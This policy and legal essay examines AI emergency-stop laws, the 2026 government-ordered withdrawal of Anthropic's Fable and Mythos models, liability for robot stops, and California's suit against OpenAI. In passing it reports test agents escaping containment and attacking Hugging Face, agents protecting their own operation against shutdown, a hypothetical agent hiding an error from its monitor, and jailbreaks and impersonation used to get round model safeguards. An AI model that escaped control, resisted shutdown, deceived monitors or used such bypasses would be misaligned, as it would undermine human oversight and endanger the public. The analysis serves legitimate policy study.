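Only one of these requires harm, but all of them require that the event has already happened. The FRONTIER Act allows an order before anything happens, but only for a much larger danger. The model must pose a threat of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The Act must also list that kind of incident, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

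Suppose testers find that a popular model will give anybody a new recipe for a nerve agent, but nobody has used the recipe. The FRONTIER Act would probably allow an order, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not. Now suppose a company's scheduling agent hides one trivial mistake from its monitor. That would be a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, although any order would have to be proportionate. The incident would not come close to meeting the FRONTIER Act's test.

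The AI Kill Switch Act may require companies to be able to take a range of measures, but the Secretary cannot order any of them until an incident has occurred. A credible risk affects only which measures are in that range. Some supporters describe the bill as broader than it is. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

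Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack, but its definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. The government could argue that a test ends when an agent enters another company's systems, and a court might agree. The drafters probably did not have this case in mind, because the printed text dates from 13 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew where the attack came from.

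The main complaint about the FRONTIER Act is that its threshold for government action is too high. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if it did no damage, but *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government could act only on large events. An official might therefore read three reports of the same model escaping its test environment and have no power to pause it, unless the reports showed that a catastrophe was imminent.

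A low trigger, by contrast, may do little to limit the Secretary's power. When Zhang and colleagues gave AI agents a say in their own shutdown, the agents protected their own operation in about a quarter of episodes. If similar behavior is common in ordinary use, the Secretary could find a covered incident at almost any large AI company. Congress could instead let minor incidents justify narrow measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one ability, and require evidence of grave danger for a full shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act lists such gradual measures, but only as something the Secretary must consider when writing rules for companies.

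Both bills could also miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but not lower it, so a developer that found a more efficient way to train an equally capable model might escape emergency orders. As computing gets cheaper, such models could also fall below the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, although the Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definition every year. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that size is a poor measure of danger, applies to both bills.

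Whatever the trigger, someone has to judge the evidence quickly. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the new under secretary's office would write the rules, license auditors, review incident reports and advise on emergency orders. If the office lacked technical staff, the Secretary might depend on the developer's own account of the danger.

Supporters also argue that a reliable stop would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares it to the brakes that let cars go fast, arguing that customers will trust agents with more important work if somebody can halt them. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The poll supports requiring that ability more strongly than it supports letting a cabinet secretary decide when to use it.

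### How soon a court may intervene

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce issues a provisional order on 1 March. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the Secretary has issued a final one. The developer can challenge the Secretary's decision in court only after a final order, which normally stays in force during the case.

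If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer might never get a court to decide whether it had been lawful. The bill allows constitutional challenges to the emergency power itself, but not an ordinary claim that the Secretary misjudged the evidence. A developer could therefore lose more than six weeks of business on one official's preliminary view. The bill does offer some protections, since the Secretary must usually give the developer a chance to fix the problem first and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. At the hearing, the government must share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order, although the Secretary chooses the hearing officer.

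Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could challenge an order in a federal appeals court at once. It could also ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The order would remain in force during reconsideration. The bill gives the company no right to a hearing or to see the evidence before it goes to court, and an unchallenged order could last indefinitely.

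The argument for keeping judges out at first is that a developer can recover from a few weeks of lost sales, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that happens because a judge lifted an order before investigators had examined the model. The argument against is that an official could use an emergency order to punish a company the government dislikes, and the company may permanently lose customers to competitors after six weeks offline. After the June restrictions, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as Perez quotes it.

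Congress could provide for both a quick stop and a quick review. A court could review a provisional order within days. The order would stay in force during the review, and the court could suspend it only if the government had almost no evidence. That would shorten an unjustified shutdown without letting a developer delay a justified one by filing a lawsuit.

### Restarts, dependent systems and copies

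The FRONTIER Act has the clearest rules on ending a stop. Each order must list the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk is no longer imminent. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days. But the Act doesn't require independent testing of the repaired model before it returns, or a return in stages. The AI Kill Switch Act and the EU rule requiring deployers to suspend risky systems set no conditions for a restart. A repair that looks complete may not be, since OpenAI's agents were back on a new message board the day after testing resumed in July.

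A hospital might rely on a model to schedule operations. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company that received an order would have to warn the hospital as soon as practicable and to the extent practicable. The Secretary would also have to consider critical infrastructure and backup systems when writing the rules for companies, but the bill does not expressly require this when the Secretary issues an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary exempt hospitals from an order, but it does not require anyone to warn them. Neither bill requires the hospital to keep a fallback or the government to compensate it.

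The largest gap in these laws is copies of a model run by outsiders. The AI Kill Switch Act is aimed at companies that serve customers from systems they operate, so it would not cover a stranger who had downloaded the model weights. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them, but not someone running a copy independently. SB 1047's duty on companies that rent out computing clusters might have covered some of these copies, but not those on privately owned machines.

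An order to stop an open model has to come before the developer releases the weights. The FRONTIER Act would allow this because it covers training and internal use and does not require a prior incident. But the Secretary would have to show that the model already presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even though nobody outside the company had used it.

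## What can go wrong when a stop is used?

In June 2026, the US government used export controls, which normally govern what companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The stop took effect within hours, but it affected many more people than the government had named, and the government and Anthropic still disagree about whether it was needed. About six weeks after the order, members of Congress introduced bills to regulate such orders.

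### From the letter to the return

Anthropic had released both models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable was for the public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

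Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the matter to senior officials (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

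Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June. A government official said that officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

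Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick warned that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

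The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since a foreign student in Ohio has an American address.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of US organisations. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies in that group. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models.

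### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs a presidential advisory council, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) adds the views of unnamed officials and a source close to Anthropic.

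| Question | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Officials asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined | Officials demanded a withdrawal within 90 minutes and gave no details, and the company never refused to fix anything |
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos | It produced routine defensive work that weaker models can also do |
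| Did Chinese access matter? | The White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to one unnamed source | The White House did not raise this when discussing the bypass |

On the first question, both accounts could be partly true. A company that keeps a model online past a 90-minute deadline has declined to withdraw it, but may not have refused to repair it.

On the second point, Anthropic has published more checkable evidence than the administration, whose public accounts gave no comparable results. Anthropic says that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and it names eight, including its own small Haiku 4.5. It also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic chose those tests and stood to gain a great deal from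 the result.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to have a licence and, unlike a new rule, needs no public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible and noted that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. One rule that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet his order covered all foreign nationals. It is also unclear what left the country, since the model weights stay on the company's servers and a user abroad sends a question and receives an answer. Regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill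 to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests they didn't already cover it.

The government could reply that answers can transfer the technology. A rival can train its own model on a large number of them, a practice called distillation, and a single answer might contain what an attacker needs to build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves rather than any particular kind of answer. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted it a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

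### A stop that reaches too far

A narrow stop requires a way to tell the target apart from everything else. When the government tried to keep foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Americans lost access too, because Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. California could order Waymo's cars off the freeways and leave them on other streets because Waymo knows which road each car is on.

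The order was also broad in other ways. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The bypass alone also makes it hard to justify withdrawing Mythos, since its trusted users already had the model with fewer safeguards. Suspected Chinese access would have been a better reason. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, a problem that outlasted the stop.

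### People who depend on the stopped system

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published an opinion article arguing that the stop handicapped defenders and did nothing to deter attackers. It cites the security expert Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the research at Anthropic's request. Fable had refused to check some code for security flaws, so the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, a request defenders make every day.

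The loss to defenders is real but easy to overstate. Fable's classifiers already blocked much security work, so defenders mainly lost Mythos, which few of them had. Anthropic also argued that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. If so, defenders could have used those models for the same work. But the organisations that had come to rely on Mythos for harder problems had no equal substitute for at least two weeks, and nobody knows how many flaws went unfixed in that time.

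Some of those users were allied governments. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the U.S. government made Anthropic cut them off a week after the presidential memorandum on military AI had sought to protect American forces from losing access in the same way. A French presidential candidate concluded that a country relying on foreign technology can lose access to it overnight.

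### Political or arbitrary use

Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict over the company's limits on military use of its models. After the June order, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated having thrown Anthropic out of his department. Officials told Axios that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026), although that order was voluntary and set up no licensing scheme. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities.

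Sacks, however, denied any link to the earlier disputes and said the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the bypass, which is roughly what happened. Perez notes that OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

This doesn't establish revenge, but the order could still have been arbitrary. On 18 June four members of the House, from both parties, asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether he had judged other models by the same standard and what would end the restriction. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) lists twelve questions in all. Most of them would have been unnecessary if the government had published its standard beforehand.

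Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two standards the government might choose. Under an incremental-risk test, officials restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restricting a model, even if other models share it. The incremental-risk test keeps restrictions rare, but officials need to know what every other model can do. The capability test is easier to apply and could cover almost any advanced model. Hoefer thinks critics of the capability test underrate it, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

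### The switch as a target

No public account of the June case describes an attack on the stop itself, but other cases show how one could happen. The malware at the Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 had reached the safety controllers. In a simpler attack, which Perez recounts from the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrator privileges. Signing stop requests makes this kind of impersonation much harder.

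An attacker might also deceive the people who order stops. In June the government acted within days on findings from one company, Amazon, which CEPA notes is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Amazon's researchers had found a working bypass, and there is no sign of bad faith. But if officials will withdraw a model based on a private report, a competitor or a hostile state has a reason to send them a misleading one.

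### Would a compulsory switch add to the danger?

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the AI Kill Switch Act. It begins with a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, and calls this good science fiction but bad policy.

Nvidia objects to kill switches in chips because attackers could use them. The same objection applies to a switch that cuts off all users of a company's AI models. One misuse would do more damage as hospitals and power companies come to rely on those models. The switch may also fail when people most need it, because the system could have changed the passwords and locked them out.

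But large companies already have this control. Anthropic took two models offline in under five hours, though no law required it to have that ability. A legal duty could make the control more standardised, and so easier to attack, or it could make companies protect it better. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) objects instead that it remains unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

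Three kinds of safeguard would reduce the danger, each at a price.

The June dispute ended with a graduated measure, a classifier aimed at a single technique. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes and how easily people can find it. A minor jailbreak might then call for a patch and a severe one for immediate action. The scale's weakness is that companies would be grading faults in their own products.

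**Divided authority.** Under US workplace law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close a plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to act. California's refinery rules let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge order one. Requiring two approvals prevents many unneeded stops but also blocks some needed ones. If two officials, judging independently, would each approve 90% of needed stops and 10% of unneeded ones, requiring both approvals would allow 81% of needed stops and 1% of unneeded ones. In practice, both officials would probably read the same report and make the same mistake, so the second approval would make less difference.

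**Tested fallbacks.** Perez wants essential services to have backups that do not depend on AI. He imagines an agent diverting electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's water. The plants would stay down for days after the agent was halted. In September 2026, a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity, with no AI involved. A fallback costs money every year, and it must remain usable under the order that stops the main system. A second model from the same developer would have been little use in June if Lutnick had named it too.

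### Weighing a false stop against a missed one

Someone deciding whether to stop a system can be wrong in two ways. They can stop a harmless system or leave a dangerous one running. On average, stopping is better than doing nothing when

**probability of harm × harm avoided > probability of a false alarm × cost of an unneeded stop**

Suppose a company hears that attackers may be able to misuse its AI service. A full stop would avoid €500 million of harm, net of its own cost, if the threat is real, and waste €20 million if it is a false alarm. The company could instead block one function, which would avoid €400 million of harm if the threat is real and waste €1 million if it is not.

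| Probability that the threat is real | Average gain from a full stop | Average gain from blocking one function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −€19.5 million | −€0.6 million |
| 2% | −€9.6 million | €7.0 million |
| 5% | €6.0 million | €19.1 million |
| 20% | €84.0 million | €79.2 million |

At 2%, for example, a full stop gains 0.02 × €500 million, or €10 million, and loses 0.98 × €20 million, or €19.6 million. It breaks even at about 3.8%. Above that, a full stop is better than doing nothing, but the narrower measure is better than both up to about 16%.

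For rare disasters, the company can't know which row of the table it is in. If 50 earlier alarms of the same kind had all been false, the share that are real could still be anywhere from close to zero to almost 6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Laboratory tests show that a model can misbehave, but not how often it will in ordinary use. When the possible harm is enormous, whether a stop is worthwhile depends almost entirely on this unknown number. With €1 trillion at stake, the €20 million stop is worthwhile if the threat has even a 0.002% chance of being real, so nearly any alarm would justify it.

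The harm avoided is just as uncertain. In June both sides accepted that Amazon's technique worked, but they disagreed about what withdrawing Fable would prevent. If attackers could get the same help from eight other models, it would prevent very little. After a successful stop, nobody can observe what would have happened if the system had stayed online.

The people who estimate these numbers seldom bear the consequences of both a missed stop and an unneeded one. An official who leaves a model running before an attack may lose their job, while an unneeded stop mostly hurts the company and its customers. The company has the opposite incentive, because it loses revenue as soon as it stops the model, and strangers may suffer most of the harm if it doesn't.

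## Who answers when a stop is missing, fails or is misused?

The parking attendant in Tempe is suing over what Starship's robot did and over what its remote operator allegedly failed to do. Her case may establish whether anyone could have stopped the robot. For a similar robot that reverses into a pedestrian, changing one fact about the stop changes who is likely to pay:

| What went wrong | Who is likely to be liable | Legal ground | Evidence that would decide it |
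|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody built a stop | The manufacturer, and perhaps the deployer that chose the robot | Defective design, or carelessness in choosing it | Earlier accidents, the cost of adding a stop, and tests of whether it would have worked in time |
| A stop existed, but the operator had no training or authority to use it | The deployer | Careless training and supervision, or vicarious liability if the operator was careless too | Training records, written rules, and the number of robots per operator |
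| The operator pressed it and the robot kept moving | The manufacturer, the supplier of a faulty part, or whoever skipped the maintenance | Defective product, or careless maintenance | Time-stamped logs, brake tests and repair records |
| Someone pressed it without cause, and a cyclist hit the stationary robot | The person who pressed it, their employer, or the manufacturer if an ordinary stop was dangerous | Carelessness, or defective design | Video, what the person could see, and how abruptly the robot braked |

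If nobody built a stop, the pedestrian must still prove that one would have made a difference. Suppose the robot hits her, pauses and hits her again four seconds later. If the operator needs three seconds to react and the link adds a half-second delay, a remote stop might prevent the second blow but not the first. If the pause lasts only two seconds, it would prevent neither. She would do better to argue that the robot should have braked by itself after touching someone.

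The manufacturer may reply that no other delivery robot has such a control. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in 1932, after two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If the company adds a stop after an accident, American courts generally don't accept the change as proof of an earlier defect, although they may accept it as proof that a stop was feasible if the company denies it was.

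Lack of training is a weak legal defence for an operator. In 1971 the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, and a court might treat a new robot operator the same way. The operator could then be legally negligent without deserving much blame, though the employer would normally pay the damages. An operator who obeyed a company rule against stopping the robot without a supervisor's approval has a better defence, and the rule is evidence against the company.

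When a stop fails, the logs may show which part failed. If the operator's command left at 2:00:01 and reached the robot at 2:00:06, the connection was too slow. If the command arrived at once but the wheels kept turning, the software or the brakes failed. A manufacturer can't simply blame the phone network, because it should have expected connections to drop. If a company destroys the logs, an American court may let the jury infer that the logs would have hurt the company's case.

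Courts judge someone who acts in a sudden emergency by what a reasonable person would do under that pressure. A passer-by who stops the robot because they honestly and reasonably think a child is in danger is therefore unlikely to be liable, but a prankster may be. A manufacturer should expect both kinds of stop, so a robot that throws its load into the road whenever someone presses the stop button may have a defective design.

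Governments are harder to sue for a mistaken stop. In 1989 American regulators found cyanide in two Chilean grapes and blocked fruit imports from Chile. Growers and importers lost a great deal of money and sued, claiming that the laboratory work was careless. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1995 because the law protects officials' policy judgements from such suits. A company that lost business through a mistaken emergency order against its AI model would probably face the same obstacle.

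### Duties after the sale

Starship runs its own robots, so it keeps control of them. A manufacturer that sells robots to a supermarket gives up control, but it may still have duties after the sale. In many US states, the manufacturer must warn buyers if it learns, or should have learned, of a substantial danger that they probably don't know about. This duty applies only if the manufacturer can identify and reach the buyers and the danger justifies the effort. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often guide judges, adopted this test in the 1990s. Under its rules, a seller has to recall a product only if the government requires it, but a seller that starts a recall voluntarily must carry it out with care.

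These rules suit products that a company can recall only by asking people to send them back. A manufacturer with a remote connection can find and disable every robot overnight. In December 2016, Samsung announced an update that would stop its remaining US Galaxy Note 7 phones from charging, because some had caught fire. The mobile network Verizon at first refused to send it out, fearing that customers with no other phone would be unable to call for help. Disabling a product can remove one danger but create another, so a manufacturer should warn users first if there is time.

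A manufacturer that can stop its robots remotely must also keep deciding whether to do so. If 1,000 robots have a newly discovered fault that gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of causing a €1,000,000 injury, the expected loss is €100,000 a day. If suspending the fleet costs €30,000 a day, Hand's test requires suspension until engineers have fixed the fault. If the chance is 1 in 50,000, the expected loss falls to €20,000 a day, and the company could reasonably keep the robots running while it prepares an update, provided it warns the owners.

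Keeping a remote stop can therefore increase a manufacturer's liability, because a claimant can argue that it knew of the danger and could have ended it. A lawsuit against OpenAI makes a similar argument about a chatbot. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman using the name Doe says she reported another user to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with offences including communicating bomb threats. The *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), apparently from the same case, asks a San Francisco court for an urgent order against OpenAI. If Doe's account is right, OpenAI had a warning and a way to act on it. She would still have to show that OpenAI owed her a duty and that suspending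 the account would have prevented harm.

Another ground for liability is negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on the job of protecting others may be liable for doing it carelessly, even if they had no duty to take it on. A robot company that advertises constant monitoring could face this claim if nobody was watching. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim against an AI developer, alongside claims for defective design and failure to warn.

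A manufacturer that leaves out a remote stop could avoid claims that it failed to use one, but it would face claims of defective design instead and have more injuries to pay for. A remote stop is likely to reduce liability for a company that monitors its products and acts on warnings, and to increase it for one that ignores the warnings it collects.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI:

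- removed or left out of its experimental models the protections that it builds into public ones
- tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with flaws that they could exploit
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped.

He also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

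OpenAI could stop its own tests, so the case is more about nobody knowing that a test needed to be stopped than about a missing off switch. On-call staff looked at the 27 June alert but did not stop the test. The alert is useful evidence for Bonta because it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it had no warning.

Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he says OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. He is also suing for public nuisance, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes as interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. Neither claim requires him to prove that a product was defective. By contrast, Florida's June lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT users includes product liability and negligence claims as well as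 unfair trade practices, and it names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it gained improperly and surrender related profits. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack counted instead, it would be about $88 million. Even the larger sum would matter less to a company of OpenAI's size than an order restricting how it tests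 models.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His first point resembles the tug owner's argument about radios. It may show that the problem is difficult, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took enough care. The reports and safeguards are relevant to whether a judge still needs to order changes, but less relevant to what happened in July.

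The two sides also disagree about disclosure. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had made only 27 of the 80 incidents public. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages, while Pusateri says it has engaged constructively with his office. Without a public description of all 80, nobody outside the company can tell how many resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many were trivial.

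A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported no further step in court, so these claims are still allegations. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." California law already stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, so OpenAI's defense will have to address its own conduct.

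### What the contract says about stopping

A business that rents an AI model usually accepts the supplier's standard terms. These typically let the supplier suspend a customer that breaks the usage rules, threatens the service's security or doesn't pay, and withdraw the service when the law requires it. The customer can stop using the model at any time, but may still owe any minimum fee it agreed to. Suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees and exclude lost profits.

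These limits put most of the cost of an unneeded stop on the customer. A furniture shop might pay €60,000 a year for a model and lose €300,000 in profit when the supplier suspends it by mistake for two weeks. A cap of one year's fees would limit the shop's claim to €60,000. If the contract also excludes lost profits, the shop might recover only two weeks' fees, about €2,300. When a government orders the stop, as in June, the supplier will usually owe no damages.

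The same terms can protect a supplier that fails to stop a dangerous agent, but only against its customer. An injured pedestrian never agreed to them and can still sue. The companies may then use an indemnity, a promise by one to cover the other's losses, to settle who finally pays. Some countries also restrict which liabilities a business can exclude. In England, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions in its standard terms must be reasonable.

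Unclear contract terms about stopping a system can cause expensive disputes. In 1990, during a payment dispute with the cosmetics company Revlon, the software supplier Logisticon connected to Revlon's computers and disabled the program that ran its warehouses. Shipments stopped for about three days. Revlon sued, and the companies settled, so no court decided whether Logisticon had the right to disable the program.

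A large customer can negotiate better terms. It might ask for advance notice except in an emergency, a partial restriction before a full suspension, a copy of the logs, and a deadline for reviewing the decision. It could ask the supplier to pay for stops caused by the supplier's mistakes. But suppliers shouldn't have to pay for every false alarm, because they would then hesitate to act on real warnings. As a fair compromise, the supplier would pay only if it acted without reasonable evidence or took too long to restore the service.

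### Perez's duty to keep a stop at every site

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, but an agent may use a dozen services whose owners have no agreement with each other. Perez would therefore impose two layers of duties by law.

The first layer combines emergency authority over the infrastructure with a duty to maintain a stop wherever somebody can halt an agent. For the furniture shop's agent, the duty could fall on the shop, the company that issues its credentials and the company that hosts the model. Supervisors and independent evaluators would also have an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. That right might have shortened the dispute over Bonta's subpoenas.

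The second layer is meant for times when the first fails. Perez argues that failure is normal in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, so he wants fallbacks that don't rely on AI. He adds that this remains true even if the leading AI companies slow down development, as their heads supported in September 2026.

Several stops protect much less if they share a weakness. If three independent stops each work 90% of the time, all three fail in about one in 1,000 emergencies. But if all three need the same login service, and that service is down 5% of the time, they all fail in about 5% of emergencies. Adding a fallback that people can run without the login service would then help more than adding a fourth stop that depends on it.

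Such a legal duty would also make compensation easier to win. In many US states, breaking a safety law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred is enough to prove carelessness, and the EU's Product Liability Directive lets courts presume a defect in similar cases. But compensation can't be the only safeguard. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The fund and three other non-profits are asking a court for an order against five AI developers before any such disaster happens.

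Under Perez's duty, each company may wait for another to act. The shop might assume that the host will notice a runaway agent, while the host assumes that the shop knows what its agent is doing. A workable law would have to specify who acts first, how long the others should wait, and when they must act without being asked.

### Does a button shift the blame?

Whenever a stop depends on a person, that person can be blamed for not using it. An operator would be a moral crumple zone if a company installed a stop button, gave them 20 robots to watch, and blamed them for any accident.

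The arrangement can also cost the victim money. Suppose her losses are $1,000,000 and a jury in a state with several liability puts 30% of the fault on the manufacturer and 70% on the operator. If the operator is the manufacturer's employee, the manufacturer normally pays both shares. If the operator is an independent contractor whose only asset is $100,000 of insurance, she collects $300,000 from the manufacturer and $100,000 from the insurer, and loses the other $600,000.

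The objection is weaker for passers-by. In most of the United States and in England, a stranger who did nothing to create a danger has no general legal duty to help, so the people who walked past Steven McCluskey on the escalator at Davis station probably had no legal duty to help him. Germany and France punish people who fail to help when they could do so safely, but someone who didn't understand what was happening would have a defence.

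The usual answer is that operators' duties should depend on whether they can actually intervene. Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. On this view, a developer that knows how a model fails should have to tell the operator who controls the stop button about those failures, and the operator should be responsible for a failure to stop only after receiving that information.

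A company can measure whether its operators are able to stop a robot in time, for example by staging 100 unannounced emergencies in a simulator with ordinary staff at their normal workload. If they succeed in 95, an operator who ignores a clear alarm has little excuse. If they succeed in only 20, the button does not work as a safeguard, and the company should add automatic braking or give each operator fewer robots. The simulation must include long uneventful periods, because Uber's safety driver in Tempe had a working brake but also hours of monotony.

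If duties depended only on capacity, however, a company could avoid them by staying incapable. It could leave out the remote stop, keep no logs and never test its staff. The rule therefore has to include capacity that the company could reasonably have created, and Perez's duty to maintain a stop is most useful here. The operator would be responsible for failing to use a brake they could have used, and the company for failing to provide the brake, training and time it could have provided.
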